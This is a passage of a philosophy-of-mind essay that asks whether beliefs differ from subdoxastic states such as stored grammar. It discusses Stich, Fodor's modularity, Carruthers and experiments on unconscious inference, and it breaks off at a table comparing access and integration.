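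Forgetting can't be the whole explanation of what Ross and his colleagues found, because the debriefing came soon after the false scores and the students presumably remembered them. They may instead have lost track of which of their other thoughts the scores had prompted. People often don't know this even at the time. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people can be unaware that something has influenced their response, and that they have little or no direct access to the mental process connecting the two.

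People can lose track of their earlier opinions as well as their reasons. In an experiment described in Grand Valley State University's *do you remember changing your mind*, students gave their views on a topic such as spanking and, two months later, read an article about it. Those who read an article against their view moved toward the middle, and when they tried to recall their original answers, their recollections were much closer to what they now believed.

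Still, we often know where we learned something. Psychologists call the process of working this out source monitoring. In a 1993 review, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that memories don't usually come labelled with their source, so a person judges the source from the memory's character and from what else she knows. A memory full of sights and sounds, for example, suggests that she was there. Such judgments are often right, but she can mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one.

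A person's conclusions about a source can change her beliefs. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which a suggestive interview gave some people a false memory of a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon. After the debriefing, more than half of these people withdrew the memory, and another 38 per cent kept it but believed in it less. Only one person remembered the ride and still believed in it. One participant accepted his father's word that there had been no ride but said, "I really still have images of the balloon". Some participants in such studies may just be agreeing politely with the experimenter. *Debriefing works*, a follow-up to a study of false news, reports that people found invented stories less believable if the researchers had already debunked them than if the stories were new to them.

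The man stopped believing in the balloon ride because he came to believe that somebody had made it up. He might have stopped believing in it even if he had really taken the ride and his father had wrongly denied it. His belief about the source changed his belief about the ride, in the way that beliefs ordinarily affect one another. Since the source itself didn't make the difference, the case isn't evidence against indifference to causal origin.

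A person can also use a belief without having any opinion about its source. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf let young children find out what was in a drawer by looking, by being told or from a clue. The three-year-olds knew what was in the drawer but often couldn't say how they had found out.

We tend to hold a belief less firmly, and risk less on it, if we got it from a rumour than if we saw the thing ourselves. So the claim about role should be only that two beliefs with the same content, held with the same confidence, work alike wherever they came from.

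### Does a belief need a history?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces contemporary discussion of belief to functionalism, the view that we should characterise mental states by their causal roles. "Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical" starts from a version of this view on which psychologists have to discover what role belief plays in cognition. If only this role matters, a belief's past is relevant only insofar as it affects what the belief does now.

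Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske give history a larger part. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan explains what a mental state represents by its function, and its function by the history that accounts for creatures having such states. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, and a diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) puts more weight on the individual's own learning. If an animal's inner state indicates the presence of food, and learning gives the state control over the animal's movements for that reason, then indicating food becomes the state's function. The state misrepresents when it occurs without food.

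Donald Davidson's 1987 paper *Knowing One's Own Mind* contains the best-known test of such views. Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and destroying him as he stands nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This creature, Swampman, goes home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson denied that it had any thoughts, because it can't recognise people it has never met and never learned the word "house" in circumstances that would give the word a meaning. Millikan had said in 1984 that such an accidental double would have no beliefs.

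Swampman would pass both of Stich's tests. If we asked it whether the chemist's had closed, it would answer as Davidson would have, and it would draw the same conclusions. So if Davidson is right, passing the tests isn't enough, and causal history is part of what makes a state a belief. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since whatever a psychologist could have predicted about Davidson's behaviour would also be true of Swampman's. Millikan replies that she is describing what beliefs are in the actual world, much as a chemist describes water, and that our reactions to an imaginary creature don't refute such a theory.

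We can leave that dispute open, because this kind of history doesn't separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. The mechanism that measures disparity presumably has the kind of evolutionary history Millikan requires, and a speaker's stored grammar is learned. If history gives beliefs their content, it can give these states their content too. Swampman's states would also divide as ours do. Like Dora's, its copy of a grammatical rule would not combine with what it said about Chomsky.

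Historical theories concern the history of a kind of state and of the mechanisms that produce it, so they don't imply that the origin of a particular opinion matters either. Millikan could therefore agree that a person has the same belief about the dot whether she learned of it from a friend or an instrument.

### A separate mark, or half of an old one?

Stich describes each of his routes to the belief about the dot as an inference. Even someone who hears about the dot from another person infers, from her belief about what that person believes, that it is displaced. So on his account, the variety of a belief's sources is just the input side of inferential integration. The variety goes beyond this only if we add sources that don't involve inference, such as seeing something for oneself.

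A state can arise from many kinds of input and still not be a belief. A child may become afraid of dogs because one bit her, because she saw one bite her brother, or because her grandmother told her frightening stories. But the fear may do little more than make her freeze when a dog appears, even while she sincerely says that this one is harmless.

States other than beliefs can also play the same role whatever causes them. In 1998, Gregory DeAngelis, Bruce Cumming and William Newsome passed a small electric current through a part of monkeys' visual cortex where cells respond to disparity, while the monkeys judged whether random dots were near or far. The current shifted their judgments toward the depth that those cells normally signal. So a visual state that the eyes ordinarily cause can apparently play its usual role when an electrode causes it.

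The integration of beliefs seems to imply that they play the same role however they were caused. Suppose a woman could reason freely from what other people told her but couldn't act on it directly. Someone tells her that the ice is thin. She already believes that if the ice is thin, the path round the lake is safer, so she concludes that the path is safer, and she takes it. One step of reasoning was enough to get round the restriction. It could work only if it also applied to the conclusions she drew from what she was told, and for that her mind would have to record which of her beliefs came from which, through every inference she made. If Harman is right, people keep no such record.

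## Why does Fodor place belief outside the modules?

Stich ended his 1978 paper with a hunch that one mechanism explains why people can neither report their subdoxastic states nor reason freely with them. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) proposed a structure for the mind that would explain both limits.

Suppose a man hears his wife call "The kettle's on". Transducers in his ears convert the sound into nerve signals, ideally without adding or losing any information. An input system for language then uses those signals to identify her words and their grammatical structure. It passes the result to his central systems, which determine what he believes and what he will do. If he remembers that the kettle broke this morning, he may conclude that she is joking or that she has bought a new one.

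Fodor argues that input systems are modules and central systems are not. He counts language as an input system, along with the senses, because it too tells us about the outside world. He thinks each sense may contain several modules, and his candidates include systems for colour, shape, faces, voices and sentence structure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) lists Fodor's nine marks of a module. A module handles one subject matter, runs whether or not we want it to, gives the rest of the mind little access to its intermediate results, and works fast, usually in under half a second. It draws on restricted information and delivers shallow outputs. It has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. Fodor offers these as typical features, not as a definition, and calls a system modular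 if it has most of them "to some interesting extent". Restricted information, shallow outputs and limited access matter most for the question of belief.

### What a module can draw on

Fodor calls the restriction on information "informational encapsulation" and considers it perhaps the most important mark of a module. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), a summary of his book, compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The computer can use only what is in the database and whatever is currently stimulating the senses. It also can't use some of the information that other mental processes can use. Without this second condition, a system with everything the person knows in its database would count as encapsulated.

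He illustrates the idea with reflexes. If an old friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that he would never hurt you. What you want makes no difference either. The blink also involves no inference, since the stimulus is supposed to trigger it directly. A chess move differs in both respects. The player reasons her way to it, and it depends on whether she is trying to win, what she thinks her opponent expects, and much else.

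Fodor argues that perception involves inference, as playing chess does, but that, like blinking, it is unaffected by much of what we believe and want. His shortest argument for this uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outward on one line and inward on the other. The line with the inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal. Wanting the illusion to go away doesn't help either. Fodor thinks animals are better off this way because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

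Fodor also uses the example of pushing your eyeball with a finger. When you look from one side of a room to the other, the room's image slides across your retinas, but the room seems to stay still. The usual explanation is that the brain areas that control eye movements also send a copy of the command to the visual system, which compensates for the movement. If you gently push your eyeball with a finger instead, the room seems to move, even though you know, and could say, that your finger is moving your eye. This example is more telling than the Müller-Lyer lines because information that the eye is moving is exactly what the visual system needs. It can use that information when it comes from the motor command but apparently not when it comes from a belief.

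Psychologists knew about such illusions long before Fodor. He quotes Jerome Bruner, who mentioned the Müller-Lyer lines but warned that they must not lead us to overlook the inference common to perception and thought. Fodor replies that whether perception involves inference is a separate question from how much of what we know can affect perception.

Fodor argues that perception uses some background knowledge but not all of it, and he explains why people may conclude that it can use all of it. The light reaching the eyes doesn't by itself settle what is out there, so the visual system has to add information. If adding information is inference, it needs premises, and some of them must come from background knowledge. This shows that perception uses some background knowledge, but not that all our knowledge is available to it. The illusions are evidence that only some is.

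Harman had argued that if inference extends down to the retina, beliefs do too. On Fodor's account, we can accept that every stage of perception involves inference and still distinguish the premises from the perceiver's beliefs, because a perceptual system takes its premises from its own store of information.

### Do beliefs alter perception?

Critics have looked for evidence that perception isn't encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people watch a mouth say "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and they hear "da". Vision evidently affects how people hear speech, but Fodor can accept this if a single speech system takes in both sight and sound. The double flash illusion is harder for him to explain. People shown one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, and no specialised system obviously handles flashes and beeps together. But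 neither case shows that a *belief* alters perception.

A better candidate comes from experiments in which a cough replaces one speech sound. Listeners who hear "The *eel is on the axle", with the cough at the asterisk, hear the incomplete word as "wheel". If the last word is "orange", they hear "peel". Their knowledge of axles and oranges may be shaping what they hear, although word associations stored inside the language module could produce the same result.

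Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion also seems to vary between cultures. In 1966 Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits reported that some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari were nearly immune. If so, a childhood spent in particular surroundings may affect how the visual system develops, but an adult still can't get rid of the illusion by learning that the lines are equal. (In 2025 Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed the cultural explanation, partly on the ground that some other animals are susceptible to the illusion.)

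In a 2016 article called *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Brian Scholl had argued more generally that none of the many reported effects of belief or desire on perception was convincing, because researchers had repeatedly made the same few mistakes. One reported effect was that people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. In 2009 Frank Durgin and colleagues told some participants that the backpack held equipment for recording their muscle activity, and the effect disappeared in that group. The other participants had presumably guessed what the experimenters expected. Many commentators on the 2016 article disagreed with its conclusion, and the dispute continues.

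Fodor's argument would hold even if some beliefs altered some perceptions. He asks how much of what we know, believe and want affects how we see, and answers "at most, less than all of it". For example, nobody has found that learning about a retinal displacement changes the depth a person sees in Julesz's dots.

### What the rest of the mind can read

Limited central access restricts the flow of information out of a module. A module's intermediate results are mostly unavailable to the rest of the mind, so the person can't become aware of them or report them. Understanding speech probably involves working out the sounds, the words and the grammatical structure in turn, but the listener normally becomes aware only of what the speaker said. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs tested people's memory for sentences in recorded passages. After hearing about 80 more syllables, they could usually still detect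 a change in a sentence's meaning, but they were poor at detecting a change in form that preserved its meaning.

Forgetting might explain that result, since a listener could be briefly aware of the structure. In 1974 David Pisoni and Jeffrey Tash found evidence that is harder to explain by forgetting. They asked listeners whether two syllables were the same. Listeners usually said yes even when the syllables differed slightly in their acoustics, as long as both fell within the range that people hear as a single consonant. But they answered faster when the syllables were physically identical, so the acoustic difference affected their speed even when they called the syllables the same.

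A system could have either restriction without the other. For example, a clerk who may consult only one filing cabinet is encapsulated, even if she has to publish all her working. A colleague who announces only his verdicts keeps his working hidden, even if he may open every file in the building and so isn't encapsulated.

Stich's isolation includes both encapsulation and limited central access. On Fodor's account, telling the viewer of the random dots about the displacement doesn't change what she sees, because her visual system is encapsulated. Dora can't use her stored rule *r* to reach a conclusion about Chomsky, because her central systems can't access the rule.

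Limited central access explains why Dora can neither report her rule nor reason with it, if report and general reasoning both depend on central systems. Encapsulation alone wouldn't explain why she can't report it, since the clerk with one cabinet is encapsulated but publishes everything. Limited access would also account for Stich's observation that conscious access and inferential integration go together, although Fodor thought Stich gave consciousness too large a role.

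Central systems are not open to everything either. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a system can be closed to one source of information and open to another. Central systems may be able to use any belief but not the raw materials of perception. So when Fodor calls them unencapsulated, we should take him to mean that they can draw on anything the person believes, not on every state in her head.

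### What a module delivers

The outputs of modules reach central systems, so we might ask whether they are already beliefs. Fodor says they are shallow, meaning roughly that they take little computation and are not very specific. The visual system might identify something as a dog or a chair, but not as a proton. A physicist can look at a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber and conclude that a proton made it, but only by using what she knows about physics and the apparatus. A visual system would need access to all that knowledge to do this by itself. We would expect shallow outputs from a system with a small database.

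It follows that many beliefs can't be the direct output of a perceptual module. No input system could produce the belief that the chemist's has closed because the landlord put up the rent. Central systems have to form it from what the person has seen and heard and what she already knew.

Even an output with a simple content needn't be a belief. Someone who measures the Müller-Lyer lines comes to believe that they are equal, but her visual system still represents them as unequal. We easily overlook the step between seeming and believing because we normally believe what we seem to see.

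### Why fixing beliefs takes more than a module

Fodor's positive argument about belief starts from what central systems do. They must combine the outputs of different modules, as when a driver connects the lorry she sees with the warning she hears on the radio. They must also compare the combined information with memory to work out what is most likely to be true. Fodor thinks scientists do something similar when they decide how well the evidence supports a hypothesis, and that support in science has two features that no encapsulated system could accommodate.

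Fodor calls confirmation "isotropic", meaning that a fact from any field may be relevant to a hypothesis in any other. He remarks that botany could in principle constrain astronomy if we could think of a way to connect them. Scientists have since found such a connection. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sudden rise in radioactive carbon in the rings that Japanese cedars formed in AD 774 and 775. Cosmic rays produce this carbon in the atmosphere, so the rings were evidence of a burst of radiation from space, which many researchers now attribute to the Sun. A system that could consult only astronomical information when thinking about the Sun could not have used this evidence.

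He also calls confirmation "Quinean", after W. V. Quine, who argued that we test our beliefs against experience together rather than one by one. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on all our beliefs, including how simple they would be as a whole if we accepted the hypothesis and how many we would have to give up. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, and some astronomers supposed another unseen planet, but nobody found one. After 1915 the same discrepancy supported Einstein's theory. The measurements of Mercury had hardly changed, but what they supported depended on which theories were available and how well each fitted everything else astronomers believed.

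Isotropy concerns which facts could be relevant to a hypothesis, while the Quinean feature concerns how all of them together determine its support. If a thinker could consult any fact she knew but only ever looked at a few at once, her thinking would be isotropic but not Quinean.

Fodor concludes that if belief fixation has either feature, a module can't carry it out. Encapsulation limits in advance what information a system may use, and isotropy rules out any such limit.

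### Is ordinary thought like science?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, thinks science is a bad model for how one person thinks. Scientists write things down, correct one another and work on a problem for years, while most individual thinking takes seconds or minutes and gets little outside help. A scientific community may connect two distant subjects even if no single member could have searched both. Carruthers adds that Fodor raised this objection in a later book but missed its point.

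Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, criticizes Fodor for relying on the comparison with science instead of experiments on how people reason and decide. He also distinguishes how people ought to think from how they do. Perhaps a rational person prefers simple theories and changes her mind no more than necessary, but people with limited time and memory may do this only roughly. A related objection, in an abstract of *Contra Isotropy*, is that the principle of isotropy conflicts with our ordinary intuitions about how we judge relevance.

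These objections damage the Quinean claim more than the isotropic one. The students learned that their scores were random but still thought they were good at spotting fake suicide notes, so they hadn't brought their opinions into line with everything else they knew. Evidence that anybody's beliefs respond to the state of the whole system is hard to find, except in the loose sense that people dislike giving up many beliefs at once.

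Isotropy is easy to observe in ordinary life. Carruthers quotes an example from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny. Max's confederate says that he drew money from their London bank today. Max might doubt him because it is a public holiday in London, because the city has had a blackout, or because somebody saw the confederate in New York at lunchtime. Max doesn't survey everything he knows, and he may well fail to think of the holiday, but he can use it if he does. Science couldn't be isotropic unless individuals had this ability, since somebody had to be able to think about cedar trees and cosmic rays together.

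Isotropy is enough for the question about belief. Dora's mind can use her rule only inside the language module, so however many other questions the rule bears on, it can't do what Max's belief about the holiday does. No state confined to a module in this way can play the role that Fodor and Stich give to belief. But Fodor's account of the mind's structure wouldn't refute the view that a state can be a belief without playing that role.

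### If the whole mind consists of modules

Some theorists accept most of what Fodor says about perception but reject his account of central systems. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and several evolutionary psychologists defend massive modularity, the hypothesis that modules also do most or all of our reasoning. There might be separate modules for reasoning about other people's thoughts, physical objects and living things. These modules would take in and produce beliefs, so proponents of the hypothesis drop some of Fodor's nine marks, including shallow outputs.

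In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers considers one argument for this view the most important. He assumes that thinking is computation. The computations must be tractable, meaning that a brain with limited time and memory can finish them. A process that had to take account of everything a person believes would face a combinatorial explosion. Even 300 beliefs can be combined in 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He therefore concludes that the mind must consist largely of processes that each work in isolation from most of the mind's contents.

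The argument doesn't justify the step from consulting many beliefs to considering every combination of them. Looking once at each of 300 beliefs takes only 300 steps. Carruthers also appealed to artificial intelligence, where he said that almost everyone assumed a modular design, but that support has weakened. Today's language models typically relate each word to all the text before it, and their designers don't divide the work by subject beforehand. The amount of computation grows with roughly the square of the text's length. These models are little evidence about brains, but they show that a computation can use a lot of information at once without needing an unmanageable number of steps. The argument's remaining point is that nobody can work out in a few seconds how all her beliefs fit together.

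Carruthers accepts that Max can use the holiday. He distinguishes the information a module can take as input from the information it can look up while processing that input, and he applies encapsulation only to the second. On his account, Max's module for understanding people stores principles about lying and belief. It infers from these that the confederate is lying if he didn't withdraw the money, and so it produces the question of whether he did. Other systems use the fact that the banks were closed to answer that he didn't. The module takes this answer as input and concludes that the confederate is lying, without having access to information about bank holidays.

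In his 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind*, Carruthers weakened the requirement further. Fodor's encapsulation puts most of a person's information permanently off limits to a module. Carruthers proposed that a process might consult only a little information on any one occasion, but that this could include any item. A reader who may take five books from a single shelf is encapsulated in Fodor's sense, while one who may take any five books in the library is limited only in Carruthers's weaker sense.

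The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a procedure of this kind in 1996. Someone who wants to know which of two German cities is larger first considers whether she has heard of only one of them. If she knows both, she might ask whether only one has a team in the top football league. She stops at the first difference and ignores everything else she knows. A procedure like this is tractable because it is short, and it doesn't have to be restricted to information about football.

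Carruthers's proposal is compatible with isotropy, since the process can draw on any belief. But it gives up the Quinean feature, because the process never takes account of the belief system as a whole. This may accurately describe most everyday thinking.

Fodor attacked this general approach in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), before Carruthers stated the weaker version. He argued that choosing what to consult is the hard part. The football league helps in comparing populations but not rainfall, and a person can tell this only by drawing on other things she knows. If she uses another short procedure to choose, we can ask how she chose that procedure.

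Fodor made a similar objection to specialised modules for reasoning. A module for detecting cheats can start only after something has identified a situation as an exchange in which people could cheat. Such exchanges don't all look or sound alike, so whatever identifies them has to deal with a much wider range of situations than the module does. Carruthers's account of Max has this difficulty too. The module for understanding people can do without information about bank holidays only because another system has connected the holiday with the bank.

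Fodor also argued that ordinary computation couldn't do this connecting. Wilson reports that, for Fodor, a computation responds only to a representation's local properties, meaning its parts and how they are arranged, much as we can check a word's spelling without looking at the rest of the page. But how much a thought complicates a plan isn't a local property. In Fodor's example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your arrangements if you meant to sail to Chicago but not if you meant to drive, even though the thought has the same parts in both cases.

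Wilson questions whether computation is local in this sense. Symbols of the form "A" and "if A then B" lead to "B" only in a system that has the corresponding rule, so what a symbol does always depends on the system around it. This is a fair objection to arguing from the definition of computation, but it doesn't explain how a system picks out the relevant belief from thousands.

Fodor and Carruthers agree that the computations we understand have to be local, but they draw opposite conclusions. Carruthers expects to find modules throughout the mind because he is confident that the mind computes. Fodor is confident that central thought isn't modular, so he concludes that we don't understand how it works. Carruthers has the more useful research programme, but he still has to explain what selects the information. He suggests that principles of salience and relevance might do the work of an executive,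 which mostly restates the problem.

His own theory keeps much of Fodor's picture. He grants that people can combine thoughts about any subjects, and he tries to explain this through language. Suppose that one module produces the thought that the toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left, and another produces the thought that it is by the blue wall. The language module can join these in one sentence. When the person says the sentence silently to herself, her speech comprehension system takes it in and makes it available to all the reasoning modules. This would give her a central arena for thoughts from different modules without a separate central processor.

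Dora's rule still wouldn't count as a belief. Her language module would use *r* to construct and understand the sentences that carry her thoughts, but *r* wouldn't appear in any of them. If Carruthers is right, we can't explain this by saying that beliefs are in an unencapsulated part of the mind and the rule is in a module, because modules produce beliefs too. We have to say instead that a belief's content can pass from the system that produced it to the others.

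The principles inside Max's module for understanding people are a harder case. One of them is that if a person didn't do something important today, he believes that he didn't do it. The module uses this principle as automatically as Dora's language system uses *r*, but unlike Dora, Max would probably agree with the principle if somebody stated it to him. He may hold it twice, once in the module and once as an ordinary belief, or he may have a single state that both the module and his general reasoning can use. We can't tell which just from knowing that the module contains the principle. We would need to find out whether his general reasoning can use the module's state.

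## Can a state be unconscious and still available to all reasoning?

Fodor agreed with Stich that stored grammar and retinal disparity are isolated from a person's beliefs, but he didn't think they are isolated because they are unconscious. His counterexample, on pages 83 to 86 of *The Modularity of Mind*, is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Most people have never heard of this rule, so if they accept it, they presumably do so unconsciously. Yet they use it in nearly every inference they make, whatever the subject. So it seems a state can be unconscious without being isolated at all.

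Fodor concludes that states are isolated only insofar as they belong to special-purpose systems. He thinks most of the unconscious states we know about are isolated because cognitive science has mostly studied perception and language, which are input systems. He also points out that much of the process by which central systems fix beliefs is unconscious. On this view, conscious access and inferential integration go together in Stich's examples only because he drew them from input systems.

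### Following a rule and believing it

The counterexample depends on what it means to accept modus ponens. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why this is harder to say than it looks. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, lets Achilles write this down as a third premise, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true, and he could go on adding premises like this forever.

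The Tortoise has all the premises he needs but doesn't draw the conclusion, and another premise won't make him. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule without first consulting a statement of it. A mechanical adding machine does this when its gears carry a one to the next column, since the rule for carrying isn't written anywhere inside it.

A mind could also store a statement of modus ponens and look it up, as some computer programs do with their rules. But something would have to apply the stored statement, and whatever did so would itself follow a rule. Because of Carroll's regress, then, we can't conclude from someone's constant use of modus ponens that she stores a statement of it, although the regress doesn't rule out that she does.

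We can apply Stich's test to modus ponens. Suppose Dora has never studied logic but follows this rule all day. A friend convinces her that if modus ponens is valid, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she doesn't know what "modus ponens" means, she won't conclude anything about Chomsky. If her friend explains it, she will probably try a few examples, find that the step seems right each time, and decide that the rule is valid. Then she will conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She had followed the rule for years without believing it was valid. She formed that belief, which she needed to reach her conclusion about Chomsky, by using the rule and noticing how well it worked.

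A linguist does something similar when she tests sentences on herself to discover a rule of English. This takes far longer, and Dora would make no progress towards discovering *r* in a few minutes. Modus ponens is therefore much easier to recognise than a rule of grammar, but in both cases a person needs a belief about the rule before she can reason from it.

That belief can even conflict with the rule she follows. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that modus ponens has exceptions. His best-known example is the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. But they had no good reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson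 would, because Carter was running second. Suppose McGee persuades a student who also believes that if modus ponens has exceptions, her textbook is wrong. She will use modus ponens to conclude that her textbook is wrong.

So "available to all reasoning" can mean either that a rule operates in inferences on any subject or that a state can serve as a premise in them. Stich's inferential integration is availability in the second sense, whereas modus ponens, as a rule that someone merely follows, is available only in the first. Even if Dora implicitly believed all along that modus ponens is valid, as most of us believe that 104 + 3 = 107, she could report this belief once somebody explained the question, so it wouldn't be an example of an inaccessible state.

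Fodor is still right that being unconscious doesn't restrict a rule to one subject. Dora uses modus ponens to reason about any subject, though she uses rule *r* only for language.

### Conclusions reached without noticing

Fodor's second ground is that much of our thinking is unconscious, which is surely true. Suppose a woman comes home to an empty house and finds herself thinking that her husband has gone to fetch their daughter. Her reasoning was unconscious, but if asked, she can report every belief she used: that the car is gone, that it is Thursday and that choir practice ends at six.

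That is enough for Stich's access criterion, which a belief can satisfy even if it affects reasoning unnoticed. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence doesn't count against it either, since a person may be unaware of a mental process and still be able to report its inputs. To separate Stich's two criteria, Fodor needs a premise the woman couldn't report even if asked but could combine with any of her other beliefs.

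### Premises that people haven't seen

Psychologists have tried to create such premises by flashing words or numbers too briefly for people to see. Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), in *Deduction without awareness*, used modus ponens. They showed students a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" for two and a half seconds. Then they flashed a number for 50 milliseconds between two strings of random characters, masks that keep most people from seeing what comes between them. Finally a visible number appeared, and the students had to say whether it was odd or even. A student who unconsciously drew the inference from a hidden 3 should already have had 8 in mind, and so should have classified a visible 8 more quickly.

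The researchers tested 54 students and analysed the results of 41, leaving out those who often failed to recognise the sentence afterwards. These students answered 21 milliseconds faster on average when the hidden number completed the inference than when it was unrelated to the sentence. None reported noticing a hidden number. A simple association between 3 and 8 should have worked in both directions, but a hidden 8 didn't make students significantly faster at classifying a 3.

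The effect didn't extend to other inferences. "There is not a 3 or there is an 8" and "there is a 3" together imply "there is an 8". People accept inferences of this form about 80 per cent of the time when they can see both premises, but the hidden 3 gave no advantage. In a later experiment, Reverberi and colleagues also found no advantage with sentences about spatial relations or sentences containing "all".

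The researchers checked whether the numbers were invisible by telling other students about the flashes and asking whether each one was a number or a letter. The 13 students in the main analysis were right 56 per cent of the time, which is slightly but significantly better than guessing. In a third experiment, they found the effect even in people who could get no information about the hidden number.

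Suppose the students did infer "8" from a number they couldn't see. Only one premise was unconscious, because they had consciously read the conditional a moment earlier and were keeping it in memory. Reading "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" may have set them up to think of 8 on detecting a 3, much as a driver is ready to brake at a red light. The hidden 3 also contributed only to the simplest kind of inference, whereas a belief that there is a 3 would have contributed to the other kinds too.

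Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) made the bolder claim that people can unconsciously solve arithmetic problems with several steps. They showed rapidly changing patterns to one eye, which can keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness for a second or more. In one experiment, the hidden picture was a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =", and people then read a visible number aloud. They were quicker when the number was the right answer, though only for subtraction. Ran Hassin, one of the researchers, later proposed his "Yes It Can" principle. According to *Definitely maybe*, it holds that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious ones can.

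If Hassin is right, we should expect to find unconscious premises with as many uses as beliefs. But in *Regressive research*, Shanks (2017) pointed out a weakness in the arithmetic experiments. After the experiment he reanalysed, 42 participants had to say whether the first digit of a hidden sum was odd or even, and 34 of them did better than 50 per cent. Sklar and colleagues excluded 25 people who had scored significantly above chance or said they had seen the sums, and based their conclusion on the other 17.

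Scores on such a test depend partly on luck, so someone who faintly saw the sums might score at chance and be classed as unaware, even though what she saw had made her read the answers faster. Shanks simulated 200 people who couldn't be affected by a sum without some awareness of it. Those who were classed as unaware were still 10.9 milliseconds faster at reading right answers, compared with 15.2 in the real experiment. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme score on one measure to be less extreme on another.

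Shanks acknowledges that his simulation doesn't rule out unconscious arithmetic. His explanation also predicts a smaller effect in the supposedly unaware group than in the whole sample, but the effect was slightly larger, though not significantly. Still, the original result no longer gives us much reason to believe in unconscious arithmetic. The third experiment on modus ponens calls for similar caution because it also relies on people who seemed unable to detect the hidden number.

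More flexible unconscious reasoning would be stronger evidence against Stich. In 2012 François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people could follow a hidden instruction to add two hidden digits. If so, the effect of the digits depends on the instruction, which is a small step towards the many uses of a belief. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, tried to repeat the result. They flashed the word "add" or "feel", then a pair of digits such as 2 and 3, and asked people whether a visible character was a number. If people had followed the hidden instruction, a visible 5 should have been easier to classify after "add" but not after "feel".

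Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people to obtain 126 whose data they could use, because many others could detect the hidden items or gave too few usable answers. The instruction made no detectable difference, and the results were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. They wondered whether asking people after every trial what they had seen had distracted them, so they ran a second experiment closer to the original. It didn't reproduce the effect either.

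The experiment most like Stich's test is in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 40 Polish speakers to give advice about imaginary people using a final word, which was flashed between masks for about 32 milliseconds. In the simplest problems, participants had to say whether a friend should hire Edward, and the hidden word was "clever" or "stupid". In harder ones, they first read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the hidden word was John's profession, "physicist" or "accountant". In the hardest, Mary wanted somebody with a science degree, so to use the hidden word "physicist", participants had to combine it with their own belief that physicists have science degrees.

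Participants answered correctly 58 per cent of the time on the simplest problems, 54 per cent on the middle group and 52 per cent on the hardest. The evidence that they did better than guessing was very strong for the simplest problems, moderate for the middle group and inconclusive for the hardest. So the hidden word had some effect, but there is no good evidence that people could combine it with what they already knew about physicists.

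The experiment doesn't show that they couldn't, either. If people score 58 per cent, and every answer is either guided by the word or a pure guess, the word guides only about one answer in six. A few mistakes in the further reasoning could hide the effect in such a small group. The comparison between the middle and hardest problems also somewhat favoured no difference between them. This makes it hard to say that participants struggled with inference in particular, rather than with using a word they had barely registered.

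Simple unconscious effects have better support. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* trained six people thoroughly and tested them over several sessions. In three of them, a hidden arrow affected responses to a visible one more than their ability to identify the hidden arrow could explain, assuming the test of awareness was at least as sensitive as the test of the effect. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* looked for an effect that depended on combining two things, in this case recognizing whether two hidden objects were related. It found no such effect. On average, 25 people took 1,415 milliseconds to judge a visible pair when the hidden and visible pairs were both related or both unrelated, and 1,414 when only one pair was related.

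### Four possible combinations

If access and integration are separate properties, a state could have both, neither or only one. The table gives the most promising candidate for each combination.

| | Integrated with the person's beliefs | Isolated from them |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | The belief that the chemist's has closed | The record of pupil size in Hess's experiment (doubtful) |
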